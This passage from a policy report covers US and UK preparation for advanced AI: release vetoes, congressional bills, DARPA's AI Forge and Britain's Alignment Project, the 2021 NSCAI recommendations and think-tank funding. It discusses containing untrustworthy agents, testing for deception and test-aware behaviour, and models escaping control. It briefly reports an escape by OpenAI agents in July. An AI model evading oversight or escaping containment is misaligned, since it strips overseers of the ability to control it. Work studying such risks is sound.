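The formula leaves out what officials might demand in return for approving a model. The James Madison Institute, a think tank in Florida, argues that an administration able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions, which could eventually include limits on what a model may say. Conner imagines an administration giving one political party's national committee early access to a new model before an election while refusing the other. He has no evidence that this has happened, but if the list of partners stays secret, outsiders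 would not find out.

Access can also favour companies that are already close to the government. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large companies have read the rules, while open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview. A small company nearing the frontier would have to guess whether its next model was covered by the rules.

How much these risks matter depends on the future:

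- In a stall, a veto would have few safety benefits to set against its potential for abuse.
- With steady progress, early use for defence is probably the most valuable kind of access. The extra time is modest, though. If open-weight models trail by six and a half months in hacking, as Epoch AI estimated, then the 12 days before GPT-5.6's approval lengthened the defenders' head start by about 6 percent. A full 30 days would add about 15 percent.
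- In a race with China, delay costs more. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), by a risk-analysis company, warned that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. Faster military use might also alarm China.
- If people are losing control of a model, tests before release may come too late, because the model could escape during development. Putting it on classified networks early would also bring it closer to weapons and secrets.

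Early access for testers and defenders is therefore easier to justify than classified deployment, provided the power to block a release has limits. In June 2026 that power had very few limits. The reports mostly treated the government as a single careful actor, and their case for early access is weaker if officials can use that access to reward or punish companies.

### Three proposals in Congress

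By 4 December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals that could set such limits, though none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards. Two Republicans, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, introduced the first version in July with Democratic support. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that it would require independent audits and incident reports from the largest developers, under uniform national standards meant to avoid rules that vary by state. Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-sponsored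 that version, has since revised it.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach.

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft from two House Democrats and one House Republican. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, so it comes closest to what Rosen and Covino wanted for internal models. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

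Putting a veto into law doesn't by itself make it safer. A Commerce regulator would be part of the department that ordered the June withdrawal, and a president who wanted to punish a company could pressure the regulator. The safeguards Conner proposes would matter more than the choice of agency. He wants any power to restrict a model to be temporary, with compulsory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

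Another difficulty is that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. At the rate METR measured in November, models would by then be handling tasks 32 times as long. Meanwhile, the White House is adding its own requirements. Its "SI Force" has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

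## Why do defence strategies ask for alignment and interpretability research?

Defence ministries want to use AI systems that nobody fully understands. Alignment research tries to make such systems do what people intend, and interpretability research tries to explain their behaviour from their inner workings. Security officials want both because officers can't safely rely on a system whose behaviour nobody can predict. A more drastic concern is that a powerful enough system with the wrong aims might be impossible to stop.

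The AI Action Plan of July 2025 gives the practical reason. In a passage quoted by Breaking Defense, it says that engineers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, and that this "lack of predictability" makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the AI minister also gave a practical reason, calling trust one of the biggest barriers to adoption. The announcement also warned that more powerful models could become difficult to control.

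The practical reason has a political advantage because it is acceptable both to people who think a machine takeover is a fantasy and to people who want to beat China to AGI.

### Other names for alignment

American security documents have mostly described this research in other words:

| Document | Phrases |
|---|---|
| National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, 2021 | "justified confidence" |
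| National security memorandum, 2024 | "safety and trustworthiness"; "security, robustness, and reliability" |
| AI Action Plan, 2025 | "AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness" |
| AI Forge, second round, 2026 | The Action Plan's three subjects, plus "AI Assurance" |

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) directed eight agencies, including the Pentagon and the National Science Foundation, to prioritise research on its two sets of subjects. It lists interpretability among the work that "may" qualify, along with privacy technology and the labelling of AI-generated images. The passage doesn't mention alignment or a funding amount.

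The Action Plan was more specific, calling for a research programme under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon. The programme's first agenda, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), uses "control" to mean techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent", which is close to the usual meaning of alignment. AI safety researchers generally use "control" more narrowly, for ways of preventing serious harm even if a system's aims are wrong. The agenda includes both kinds of work.

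It also describes two ways a system's aims can go wrong. In goal misspecification, the training objective doesn't capture what people want. A maintenance system rewarded for closing repair requests might close them without repairing anything. In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns something that works in training but fails badly in a new situation. A drone that learned to follow military convoys on empty desert roads might follow buses in a city.

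The choice of words can affect what gets funded. An agency could spend its whole "reliability" budget on problems such as faulty sensors and jamming, but a system can reliably pursue the wrong aim, and one that resists enemy tampering may still deceive its owner. In its agenda, DARPA avoids this by asking for tests that look for deception and check whether models behave differently when they recognise a test.

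A bigger difference is that DARPA judges a system mainly by whether it does what its operator intends. A model that met this standard perfectly would obey an official who wanted to spy on political opponents. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about this kind of problem, because Anthropic wanted limits that a customer couldn't override. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), defines alignment more broadly to include avoiding harmful side effects and staying under human oversight, but it doesn't specify whose oversight.

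The vocabulary changed again in September 2026, when President Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate. "Superintelligence" used to distinguish the hypothetical systems that most worry alignment researchers from ordinary software, so it will be harder to tell whether an official document is about those systems or ordinary software.

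### What AI Forge pays for

DARPA runs AI Forge with the National Science Foundation and CAISI. In January 2026 they brought together eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies to agree on research problems. The first agenda, from June, set 15 problems for university teams, including these:

- **Finding the causes of a decision inside a model.** Many current methods show only that some feature was associated with a decision. DARPA wants to know which internal mechanism caused it, well enough for operators to predict what the model will do under stress.
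- **Tracing slow failures from outside.** Some failures appear only after a long series of actions, and investigators may have no access to the model's inner workings.
- **Containing AI agents that may be untrustworthy.** Checking every action beforehand would be too slow, so DARPA suggests requiring approval for high-stakes actions and auditing the rest statistically.
- **Correcting an agent while it works.** Operators might change its instructions, alter its internal activity or take away its tools.

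The second round has nine problems, according to AI Forge's *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*. One is how to control AI systems that do research and run experiments by themselves, which is also IFP's main concern.

Each university can submit one five-page proposal per round. The best teams present their ideas at a "pitch day", and the winners get funding for 12 months. Matthew Marge, the programme manager, mentioned projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more in a letter included in the forum post *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*. AI Forge capped the first round at $1.5 million per project, not counting compute. In August its website listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. A team that began in late 2026 would finish in late 2027, by which time companies would probably have replaced the models it studied.

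### Britain's Alignment Project

Britain announced its Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million in funding. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted that the announcement came a week after the White House called for similar funding. By February 2026 the funding had grown to £27 million, and AISI had chosen 60 projects from more than 800 applications. That averages about £450,000 per project.

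The projects are more varied than DARPA's problems. LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so people can follow the reasoning. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying which rules and incentives would keep AI systems useful and safe.

Only part of the £27 million is public money. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth, and Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and several philanthropies also contributed. Amazon's contribution included £5 million in cloud credits, according to Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). The companies gain from better alignment methods but would gain less from a study showing that their own models are unsafe, so it is important that they don't choose the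 projects. AISI used outside reviewers and a moderation board, though the project's advisory board includes a Google DeepMind scientist and an OpenAI board member.

In February the government said a second round of AISI's *The Alignment Project* would open in the summer. According to a later notice on the project, a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely, although the institute expected to offer other academic grants.

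### How the sums compare

Companies rarely publish what they spend on alignment, so the table uses other kinds of spending for scale.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| One AI Forge project, first round | Up to $1.5 million, plus compute |
| One such project for each of the 15 problems | Up to $22.5 million, plus compute |
| Alignment Project, 60 grants | £27 million (about $36 million) |
| Training GPT-4, as reported | $78 million |
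| One round of Genesis Mission awards, October 2026 | $159 million |
| Chip racks for the Solstice supercomputer | About $4 billion |

The Genesis Mission figure comes from *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026). That single round of awards for using AI in science was more than four times the size of the whole British fund, which is less than half the reported cost of training one model that OpenAI released in 2023. *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI* (Quinn) asks whether safety investment can keep pace with the industry's growth, and on these figures public money alone can't.

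IFP proposes that CAISI subsidise compute for alignment teams at companies, which already have the best models and many of the specialists. But at $3 per chip per hour, $10 million would rent only about 380 chips for a year. A company with 100,000 chips could provide more than twice as many by moving 1 percent of them to alignment. IFP also wants incentives for companies to shift compute to alignment if their automated research crosses agreed danger thresholds. These incentives could matter much more than the subsidy.

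Alignment research may also be starting to benefit more from extra compute than from extra staff. IFP cites an experiment in which Anthropic's models and two human researchers each worked on an open problem in AI safety for five to seven days. The models achieved a 97 percent improvement and the researchers 23 percent. One experiment doesn't show that models can do all alignment research, and people still have to check the results, particularly when models study systems like themselves.

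### How much difficulty matters

People often say that alignment research matters most if alignment is hard. This is true only up to a point. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that the chance of still not having a solution when one is needed is

chance of failure = e^(−R/D)

where R is the amount of research by that time and D is the difficulty of the problem, in the same units. The table shows what one extra unit of research achieves if the world would have done 10 units anyway.

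| Difficulty | Chance of failure, 10 units | Chance of failure, 11 units | Reduction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005% | 0.002% | 0.003 |
| 10 | 36.8% | 33.3% | 3.5 |
| 100 | 90.5% | 89.6% | 0.9 |

If R is the amount of research and D is the difficulty of the problem, a little more research reduces the chance of failure at a rate of (1/D) × e^(−R/D), which for a given R is highest when D equals R. If the problem is easy, companies will solve it without help. If it is extremely hard, a few more grants will make little difference, and a government would do better to put its effort into slowing development.

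The benefit to adoption doesn't depend on difficulty in the same way. If AI progress stalled, hospitals and armed forces would still want to know when they could trust their models. In a race, companies would be most likely to adopt methods that take little time, so research that reduces the time alignment takes would be especially useful. Grants made after people had started to lose control of a system would come too late, but earlier work on containment could still help. The OpenAI agents' escape in July shows why somebody should be doing that work now.

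### Does safety research speed up AI?

Alignment research can make AI more capable as well as safer. Training models on human ratings is the best-known example. Researchers developed the method partly for alignment, and it helped turn language models into products that millions of people wanted to use.

Some of the publicly funded work could have the same effect. One of the British grants supports Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who are working on a training method with more predictable results. They will also test whether a technical change speeds up training and improves the model's performance. In DARPA's launch announcement for AI Forge, a National Science Foundation official said it would "propel advancements in AI capabilities".

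DARPA's agenda also covers continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data while in use. DARPA thinks the benefits outweigh the risks and wants to protect such systems from enemies who feed them false data. Success at this would make it easier to deploy models that keep changing after testing.

The usual reply is that companies already spend so much on capabilities that public grants can't noticeably speed up progress. This is convincing for studies of existing models but less so for new training methods, because a single good idea can spread to every company. AI Forge also encourages open-source licences, so foreign developers could use the results. That is welcome if a method only makes models safer, but not if it mainly makes them stronger. In Gan's model, the most valuable thing to learn before deciding how much to fund was whether safety research advances dangerous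 capabilities. Grant reviewers could ask this about each proposal.

### Would companies do the work anyway?

DARPA says that AI Forge will complement commercial research by concentrating on problems with no immediate payoff. Some of its problems fit this description, such as building an agent that can work with secret and unclassified files without mixing them up, which few ordinary customers need. But it also covers containing and correcting agents, which every company that sells them needs to do. The companies helped to choose the problems, and they had no reason to object if the government offered to pay for research they wanted.

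After the Action Plan came out, Joe O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) asked that the programme cover subjects that industry neglects, such as how AI systems interact. The first agenda did include defences for groups of agents.

Duplication is a greater risk for IFP's subsidy. If a company that received $10 million cut its own alignment budget by $8 million, the public would get only $2 million of extra research. CAISI could require companies to maintain their own spending, but it would need access to their accounts to check. Some duplication is useful, because a company's claim that its model is safe is more believable if a university team with no stake in the company gets the same result.

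### When explanations mislead

Interpretability could do harm if officials trust a wrong explanation. DARPA warns that automated tools may produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives" and lead people to trust them too much. A commander who sees a clear explanation for a target recommendation may be less likely to question it than one who sees only the recommendation.

The new emphasis on assurance makes incomplete explanations more dangerous, because certification officials want evidence that lets them approve a system. A method that explains most of a model's decisions might still miss the rare decisions that matter most. Researchers can test their tools by planting a hidden flaw in a model and asking another team to find it, or by using an explanation to predict what the model will do in a new situation. Until a tool passes tests like these, agencies should treat its explanations as leads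 for investigators, not as grounds for approving a weapon.

### Why fewer reports ask for it

Alignment research recurs less than most of the other measures. In the earlier comparison, it appears in three of the five complete rows, while technical staff appear in all five, and public compute, evaluation and weight security appear in four each. Only early state access appears less often. It is in two rows and is central in both, while alignment research is central in only one.

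Time probably explains part of this. Players in a two-hour crisis exercise can use an evaluation team or an emergency plan, but not a grant that takes a year or more to produce results. SCSP's memo is about reaching AGI quickly, and SCSP may have seen alignment research as competing for talent and compute. Other authors may assume the companies will do the research.

The count also depends on the words one looks for. FAS participants compared AI to a weapon that the armed forces wouldn't deploy if it were unreliable, so counting research on reliability would give the measure more weight in that row. The forum report alone understates how much FAS wants this research. In other documents, FAS has asked the government to favour interpretable AI when it buys systems for high-stakes uses, and to sign agreements with companies and research groups for interpretability studies.

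## Did the same recommendations exist before the reports spoke of AGI?

A federal commission recommended research on interpretability in March 2021, 20 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It also wanted more technical staff in government, a public computing programme and better testing of AI systems. It paid less attention to the theft of models, and its main recommendations on testing did not include access to companies' models before release.

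Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018 to advise on AI, defence and American competitiveness. Eric Schmidt chaired it, and the other 14 commissioners included executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The commission published proposals every few months before its final report. In the *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020), the chairmen mentioned a new text generator that wrote paragraphs "as if written by a human".

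AGI was a small part of NSCAI's work. Its *Blueprint for Action* (2021) lists 11 priorities for AI research. The last, "Toward more general AI," covers unsolved scientific problems such as common sense and learning without supervision. Nothing in the list suggests that government should prepare for the arrival of general AI.

### The six measures in 2021

| Measure | NSCAI in 2021 | Later reports on AGI |
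|---|---|---|
| Government talent | Specialist corps, a part-time reserve and a new academy | Model evaluators and a reserve for emergencies |
| Public compute | $30 million a year for researchers, at first | Anything from evaluation budgets to a military AGI cluster |
| Evaluation | Tests of systems the government uses | Also tests of companies' models for dangerous abilities |
| Weight security | Cybersecurity rules for federally funded research | Defences against state hackers at AI companies |
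| Early state access | Not among the main testing recommendations | Testing or use before public release |
| Alignment research | Robustness, interpretability and control of behaviour | Also deception and containment |

NSCAI's *Technical Talent in Government* calls the shortage of technical staff the greatest obstacle to being ready for AI by 2025. It attributes the shortage less to low pay than to the difficulty of doing meaningful work with modern tools. It recommends that each department have a Digital Corps modelled on the Army's Medical Corps, with its own training and promotion rules. It also proposes a National Reserve Digital Corps, whose members would keep their ordinary jobs and work for the government at least 38 days a year, and a US Digital Service Academy, which would train civil servants as the military academies train officers.

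Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that academy students would get free tuition, room and board in exchange for five years of federal service. The first 500 would enrol in the third year of a seven-year plan. If Congress had started the plan in 2021, those students would have entered in about 2024 and finished a four-year degree in about 2028. That schedule suits a long technological competition but would be of little use to anyone who expected AGI within a year or two.

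The recommendation for a reserve has lasted better, though the reservists' job has changed. The commission wanted reservists to teach, advise and write software every year, whereas Rosen and Covino propose reservists who would hold security clearances and wait for a crisis.

The commission proposed NAIRR, the national computing programme for researchers, because universities and small companies could no longer afford the computing that large companies used. It asked for an initial $30 million a year, plus contributions from companies, to pay for cloud services and staff. Using cloud services would avoid the cost of starting a government-run data centre.

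The official task force soon requested $2.6 billion over six years, according to Stanford HAI's *New Report Details Costs and Structure of a National AI Research Resource* (2023). That averages about $430 million a year, more than 14 times the commission's figure, though the two sums aren't strictly comparable because the commission had expected the programme to grow. AGI probably explains little of the increase, since the task force did most of its work before ChatGPT and its purpose was still to give researchers access.

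**Evaluation.** NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* is mainly about systems the government itself uses. The commission feared that unreliable systems would fail in the field and that officers would then refuse to use them. It wanted the Pentagon to test such systems continuously, and NIST to supply standards and measurements. CAISI, which is part of NIST, now also tests for abilities a company's model may give an attacker, even if no agency buys the model.

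NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* addressed weight security in its chapter on technology protection, which warns that stealing a trained model "essentially provides malicious actors access to a final product". Its proposals would only have required institutions that took federal research money to follow good cybersecurity practice, and government laboratories to encrypt critical data. A company that trained a model with its own money would have had no new duties.

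The commission also expected AI to spread whatever the government did. NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021) observes that algorithms are often easy to obtain and that many military uses need only modest resources. On that view, guarding one company's weights would achieve little. By March 2024, a government-commissioned report by Gladstone AI was instead warning that somebody could steal an advanced system from a leading laboratory and use it against the United States (Claims Journal, 2024). Gladstone linked the danger to a race between laboratories that openly intended to build AGI.

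**Early state access.** The closest equivalent in the commission's chapter on testing is a review of the most sensitive systems that agencies use. The *Blueprint* does use the phrase "early access", but to mean that young companies should meet military customers sooner. In 2021 the commission mainly wanted the government to become a better customer, which included testing systems before buying them.

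**Alignment research.** The commission's research priorities included better ways to "explore, predict, and control" a system's behaviour, and studies of how several AI systems interact. DARPA's AI Forge covers both. The commission worried about brittle systems, enemy tampering and accidents, while DARPA now also asks for tests that look for deception.

NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation* recommends doubling non-defence AI research spending every year until it reached $32 billion in fiscal year 2026, compared with about $1 billion in 2020. That is far more than the sums now proposed for alignment, although it was meant to cover the whole field of AI.

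### What Congress enacted

Congress acted on some of the commission's ideas before the final report came out. The defence law for fiscal year 2021 contained the National AI Initiative Act, which:

- created a White House office to coordinate federal AI research;
- set up the task force to plan NAIRR;
- gave the existing programme of national AI research institutes a basis in law;
- authorised AI research funding at four agencies, including NIST.

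The commission said the task force carried out part of one of the commission's earlier recommendations. NSCAI's *Technology Protection* also praises a section of the law that required federally funded researchers to disclose foreign support.

The proposed new institutions made less progress. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, asked technology leaders about the academy only as a concept. Some time after May 2022, the Modern War Institute at West Point was still discussing the academy and the reserve as institutions to be created. A version of the reserve has since appeared as a "Strategic Reserve". According to ARI's *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI*, it depends on executive action and has no funding from Congress, so a later president could easily drop it.

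NAIRR operates, but Congress has still not given it a permanent basis. The U.S. Senate's *S. 4441* (2026), which two Republicans and two Democrats introduced in April, would do so. Congress quickly approved an office and a plan, but the parts that needed buildings, salaries or computers were delayed. Much of the advice in later reports therefore concerns work the government already knew about but had not done.

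### From the commission to SCSP

Schmidt later founded SCSP, which continued the commission's work. Comparing the two bodies' recommendations shows whether one group's list changed once AGI became the subject.

SCSP's AGI memo of January 2025 still presents AI as a contest with China and still calls for White House leadership and more federal money. It repeats the commission's concern about research security and intellectual property theft, and it cites the commission's final report when warning about AI-enabled biological weapons, cyberattacks and propaganda.

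The later recommendations were larger in scale and more urgent. In early 2020 the commission asked for a pilot of NAIRR. Five years later, SCSP criticised the Biden administration for preferring "pilot programs" to moonshots, and expected the "next level of AGI" that year. The commission had written in its draft report that most AI progress should remain with companies and universities, but SCSP wanted the government to have its own AGI cluster.

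SCSP also reversed one of the commission's judgements. In 2021 the commission thought export controls on AI algorithms would probably fail, because so many people already had the algorithms. It preferred controls on the equipment for making advanced chips. SCSP asked for strict controls on source code and training data as well as hardware designs. The reversal may be a reasonable response, since the leading American companies had become much more secretive and had more to protect.

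Other additions, such as the options for attacking hostile AGI systems, have no obvious precedent in the commission's chapters on testing, talent or technology protection. SCSP also wanted the officials who counter the spread of chemical, biological and radiological weapons to cover AGI.

The memo left out testing and research on trustworthy AI, although the commission had given them a chapter. SCSP still addressed talent in its *Talent Memo* (2025), which followed in March and warned that the country could lose its lead unless companies and government attracted and kept the best people.

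A six-page memo has to leave out most of what a report of more than 700 pages contains, so each omission is weak evidence by itself. Still, if SCSP had only wanted to relabel the old list, it could easily have kept the item on testing. It kept and expanded the items that help to win a race. SCSP gave no figure for the cluster, beyond saying that several moonshots would be affordable, so the cluster's cost can't be compared with the commission's budgets.

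### RAND before and after AGI

RAND offers a second comparison, because some of the same people wrote on nearly the same question twice. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?*, described four futures according to who controls AI:

- American companies, with little regulation;
- the US government, after it takes over development;
- Chinese organisations, after a surprise breakthrough;
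- an international partnership of governments, companies and universities.

Pavel and colleagues mentioned AGI once, as a later development for which governments could practise by regulating existing AI. Their four main recommendations were to build resilience to AI-enabled threats, look beyond traditional regulation, keep supporting innovation, and work with companies on forecasts, war games and plans. To go beyond traditional regulation, they suggested requirements for assessing AI and controls on the spread of very capable models. Their advice on innovation included funding "national AI resources". They noted that government could not pay competitive salaries but did not propose a hiring programme.

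The 2025 report put AGI in the title and expanded the four futures to eight. It still covers who leads and how concentrated development is, but adds futures in which AGI weakens both the United States and its rivals or never arrives. It also drops the specific policy recommendations. The two publications therefore don't support the idea that RAND simply attached its old advice to AGI, at least in this line of work.

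Two older ideas did reappear elsewhere at RAND. In 2023 the team wrote that AI might become "an actor, not just a factor" in world politics, which is close to the fourth of Mitre and Predd's five problems. The advice to run war games came before the "Day After AGI" exercises, which RAND now runs in large numbers.

The team also changed its assumption about hardware controls. In 2023 it thought computing power was too widely available for them to be enough. By 2025 it accepted that American export controls could affect how many developers reached AGI. Controlling compute makes more sense under the later assumption, whatever one thinks of AGI.

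### Solutions that wait for problems

Political scientists have long argued that a proposal can be older than the problem it is supposed to solve. Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen set out the idea in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (1972), which deals with organisations such as universities, where goals are unclear and people drift in and out of decisions. Problems, solutions, participants and occasions for making a choice pass through such an organisation fairly independently, and the outcome depends heavily on which of them arrive together. They describe a computer as "an answer actively looking for a question", and not only as a solution to a payroll problem that someone discovers when needed.

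They tested the idea with a computer simulation of 10 choices, 20 problems and 10 decision-makers over 20 periods. Problems and people moved between choices. The organisation could make a choice once the people attached to that choice had enough energy to deal with its problems. Often it chose before any problem had arrived, or after the problems had moved elsewhere, so the decision solved nothing.

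John Kingdon applied a similar idea to the US government in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), after interviewing people who worked on health and transport. In his account, specialists develop proposals while problems and politics change independently. Occasionally a crisis or an election opens a "policy window", and advocates offer their existing proposals as the solution. Supporters of urban public transport, for instance, first offered it as a cure for traffic jams, then for pollution, and then for the energy shortage.

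Public compute fits this pattern fairly well. The commission wanted it so that universities could keep up with large companies, and Stephenson later listed it among the possible preparations for AGI. ChatGPT in 2022 and Mythos Preview in 2026 gave advocates a chance to push for it.

The theory is also a reason to look at who supplies a solution. Executives from cloud companies sat on a commission that preferred cloud services to a government data centre, and RAND recommended war games, which it is skilled at running. Neither fact shows bad faith. Renting cloud services was sensible for a programme that would start at $30 million a year, and an institution knows most about its own methods.

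### A need that nobody met

A less suspicious explanation for the same history is that people keep asking for something because they still don't have it. The commission warned in 2021 that the government lacked technical staff, and in late 2025 CAISI had just over 20 people. An adviser who dropped the request in between to appear original would not have helped the government.

Kingdon's account is compatible with this. He thought proposals survived among specialists partly because they were workable and affordable, so a proposal's long survival can count modestly in its favour. Having a plan ready also helps, since officials have little time to invent one during a crisis.

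If reports recommended a measure before they spoke of AGI, people didn't first arrive at it by thinking carefully about AGI. Reports on AGI may offer a new reason for hiring engineers, but the recommendation itself isn't new. Its age doesn't show that the new reason is wrong.

### How to tell the two apart

If authors had examined what AGI required, we would expect both the proposals and their justifications to have changed. If they only applied existing proposals to a new problem, the justifications should have changed more than the proposals.

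| What to look at | Suggests a ready-made solution | Suggests a response to a real need |
|---|---|---|
| Size | The amount follows the money on offer | The amount follows an estimate of the work |
| Urgency | Slow projects stay on the list when AGI seems near | Authors drop slow projects or speed them up |
| Design | Only the reasons change | The job changes to fit the danger |
| Limits | The authors want it in every future | The authors say when it would be useless |
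| Completion | They keep asking after they get it | They stop, or ask for something specific that is missing |

The proposed budgets are mixed evidence on whether AGI changed the recommendations. CNAS based CAISI's budget on the number of specialists it would need, as one would hope. But the largest known increase in NAIRR's cost came before AGI was a common argument for NAIRR, and SCSP gave no cost estimate.

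The academy is the best case for examining urgency. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, written for crises that might last weeks, recommends a reserve, which could be ready sooner than a new university. None of its six recommendations about staff is to create a university.

The measures differ most in how much their designs have changed. Evaluation now includes a different task, and weight security has gone from a condition on research grants to defences against the world's best hackers. NAIRR has changed much less. NSF runs it with 13 other federal agencies and 28 outside partners, much as the commission suggested, while nobody has built SCSP's cluster. Of the six measures, general research compute therefore looks most like an older proposal with an added justification. Strong weight security and early state access look least like older proposals, because the commission proposed only a weak version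 of weight security and apparently no version of early state access.

Few authors meet the fourth test. Stephenson does, because he warned that some options might be unnecessary or counterproductive if AI developed gradually.

These tests can't isolate the effect of the idea of AGI, because the technology changed during the same years. By 2026 companies had models that could find and exploit software flaws, and a government with no interest in AGI would have had good reason to test them. A change in a recommendation's design may therefore be a response to existing models, even in a report with AGI in its title.

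The last test may soon be possible with early government access to models. The US government has had a form of this access since the summer of 2026, at least with the leading companies. Reports that still recommend it should now be able to specify what is missing, such as access to models that companies use only internally.

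## Do shared funders and staff explain the agreement?

Shared funding helps explain why so many American institutions write about preparing for AGI, but there is much less evidence that donors chose what those institutions recommend.

The most important donor is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It mainly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The couple's foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff and works closely with Coefficient, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy are one source of money, though RAND lists them separately.

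### Who paid for the reports

RAND paid for the Robot Insurgency report out of its operating income and gifts. Besides Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy, Smith and colleagues name six sources of gifts: Founders Pledge, a charity for entrepreneurs who promise to give away some of their wealth; Longview, which advises large donors; Jaan Tallinn, who helped to create Skype; DALHAP Investments; Ergo Impact; and Charlottes och Fredriks Stiftelse. RAND says its donors "have no influence over research findings or recommendations".

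CNAS thanked only Founders Pledge for supporting *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, and says it keeps sole editorial control of its work. The Future of Life Institute paid for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) forum and report and helped organise the forum, so it was more closely involved than the other donors. FAS notes that the report doesn't necessarily reflect its funders' views. SCSP's main link is to its founder, Eric Schmidt. Winters (2022) noted in *Playing Both Sides* that Schmidt was heavily invested in AI companies.

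Coefficient's older grants are public. One record, Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, covers $5.5 million that RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could spend as he chose. Here it is with the other known gifts to RAND and CNAS:

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | April 2023 | $5.5 million | Good Ventures |
| RAND | October 2023 | $10.5 million | Good Ventures |
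| RAND | April 2024 | $2.5 million | Good Ventures |
| RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center | After July 2024 | $6 million | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | May 2025 | $2.5 million | Good Ventures |
| CNAS | August 2017 | $260,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| CNAS | October 2020 | $117,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| CNAS | July 2022 | $5.1 million | Good Ventures |
| CNAS | After July 2022 | $8.3 million | Good Ventures |

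That makes $27 million for RAND and almost $14 million for CNAS. Both totals are minimums, and RAND's excludes a July 2024 gift. Not all of the money was for AI. Matheny used part of the October 2023 gift for a China research centre and RAND's graduate school.

Other donors had different interests. RAND earns most of its income from government clients. Carnegie Corporation, a foundation, began supporting a CNAS project on AI and international security in 2018, according to its records. CNAS also takes money from arms companies. *Big Ideas and Big Money* (2025), a study by Freeman and Cleveland-Stout for the Quincy Institute, found that Pentagon contractors had given CNAS more than $6 million in about five years. The Quincy Institute argues for a more restrained American foreign policy and often criticizes such funding.

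RAND also has a direct stake in one of the six measures. METR announced in *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) that a group of philanthropists had raised about $38 million for Canary, a joint project with RAND to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities, with about $17 million going to METR. RAND was therefore already developing evaluations when the players in its exercises asked for more of them.

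### Counting the overlaps

The eight documents compared earlier come from six institutions, which form 15 possible pairs. We count a pair as linked if one donor has supported both institutions, directly or through a parent organisation, and we treat Coefficient, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures as one donor. By this definition, RAND, CNAS and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy are all linked to one another, which makes three linked pairs out of 15. The Institute is included because it grew out of Rethink Priorities, a research group that Open Philanthropy had funded.

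This overlap is larger than it sounds, because the three institutions produced five of the eight documents, including the only two that cover all six measures. Tallinn also has an indirect link to a fourth institution, because he co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which paid for the FAS report.

If shared money produced agreement, linked documents should resemble each other more than unlinked ones. The five complete rows in the earlier table allow a rough check. When each of the six measures is marked as present or absent, linked pairs of documents match on 3.3 measures on average and unlinked pairs on 3.7.

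However, this result depends on RAND's exercise report, which has an unusually short list because of its format. Without it, the only linked pair is CNAS and Rosen and Covino, who agree on all six, while the unlinked pairs agree on four on average. The sample is too small to show whether common funding makes any difference.

Adding more institutions would reveal more links. Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report* names CNAS, IFP and the Institute for Security and Technology among the organisations one of its funds supports. That fund is fairly small. It spent just over $1 million on frontier AI risks in the first half of 2026, according to Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026*. Coefficient also funds work in Britain. Open Philanthropy lists $5.4 million for an AI governance programme at Oxford and $3 million for the Centre for the Governance of AI, so British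 agreement with American reports isn't always independent.

### People who move between them

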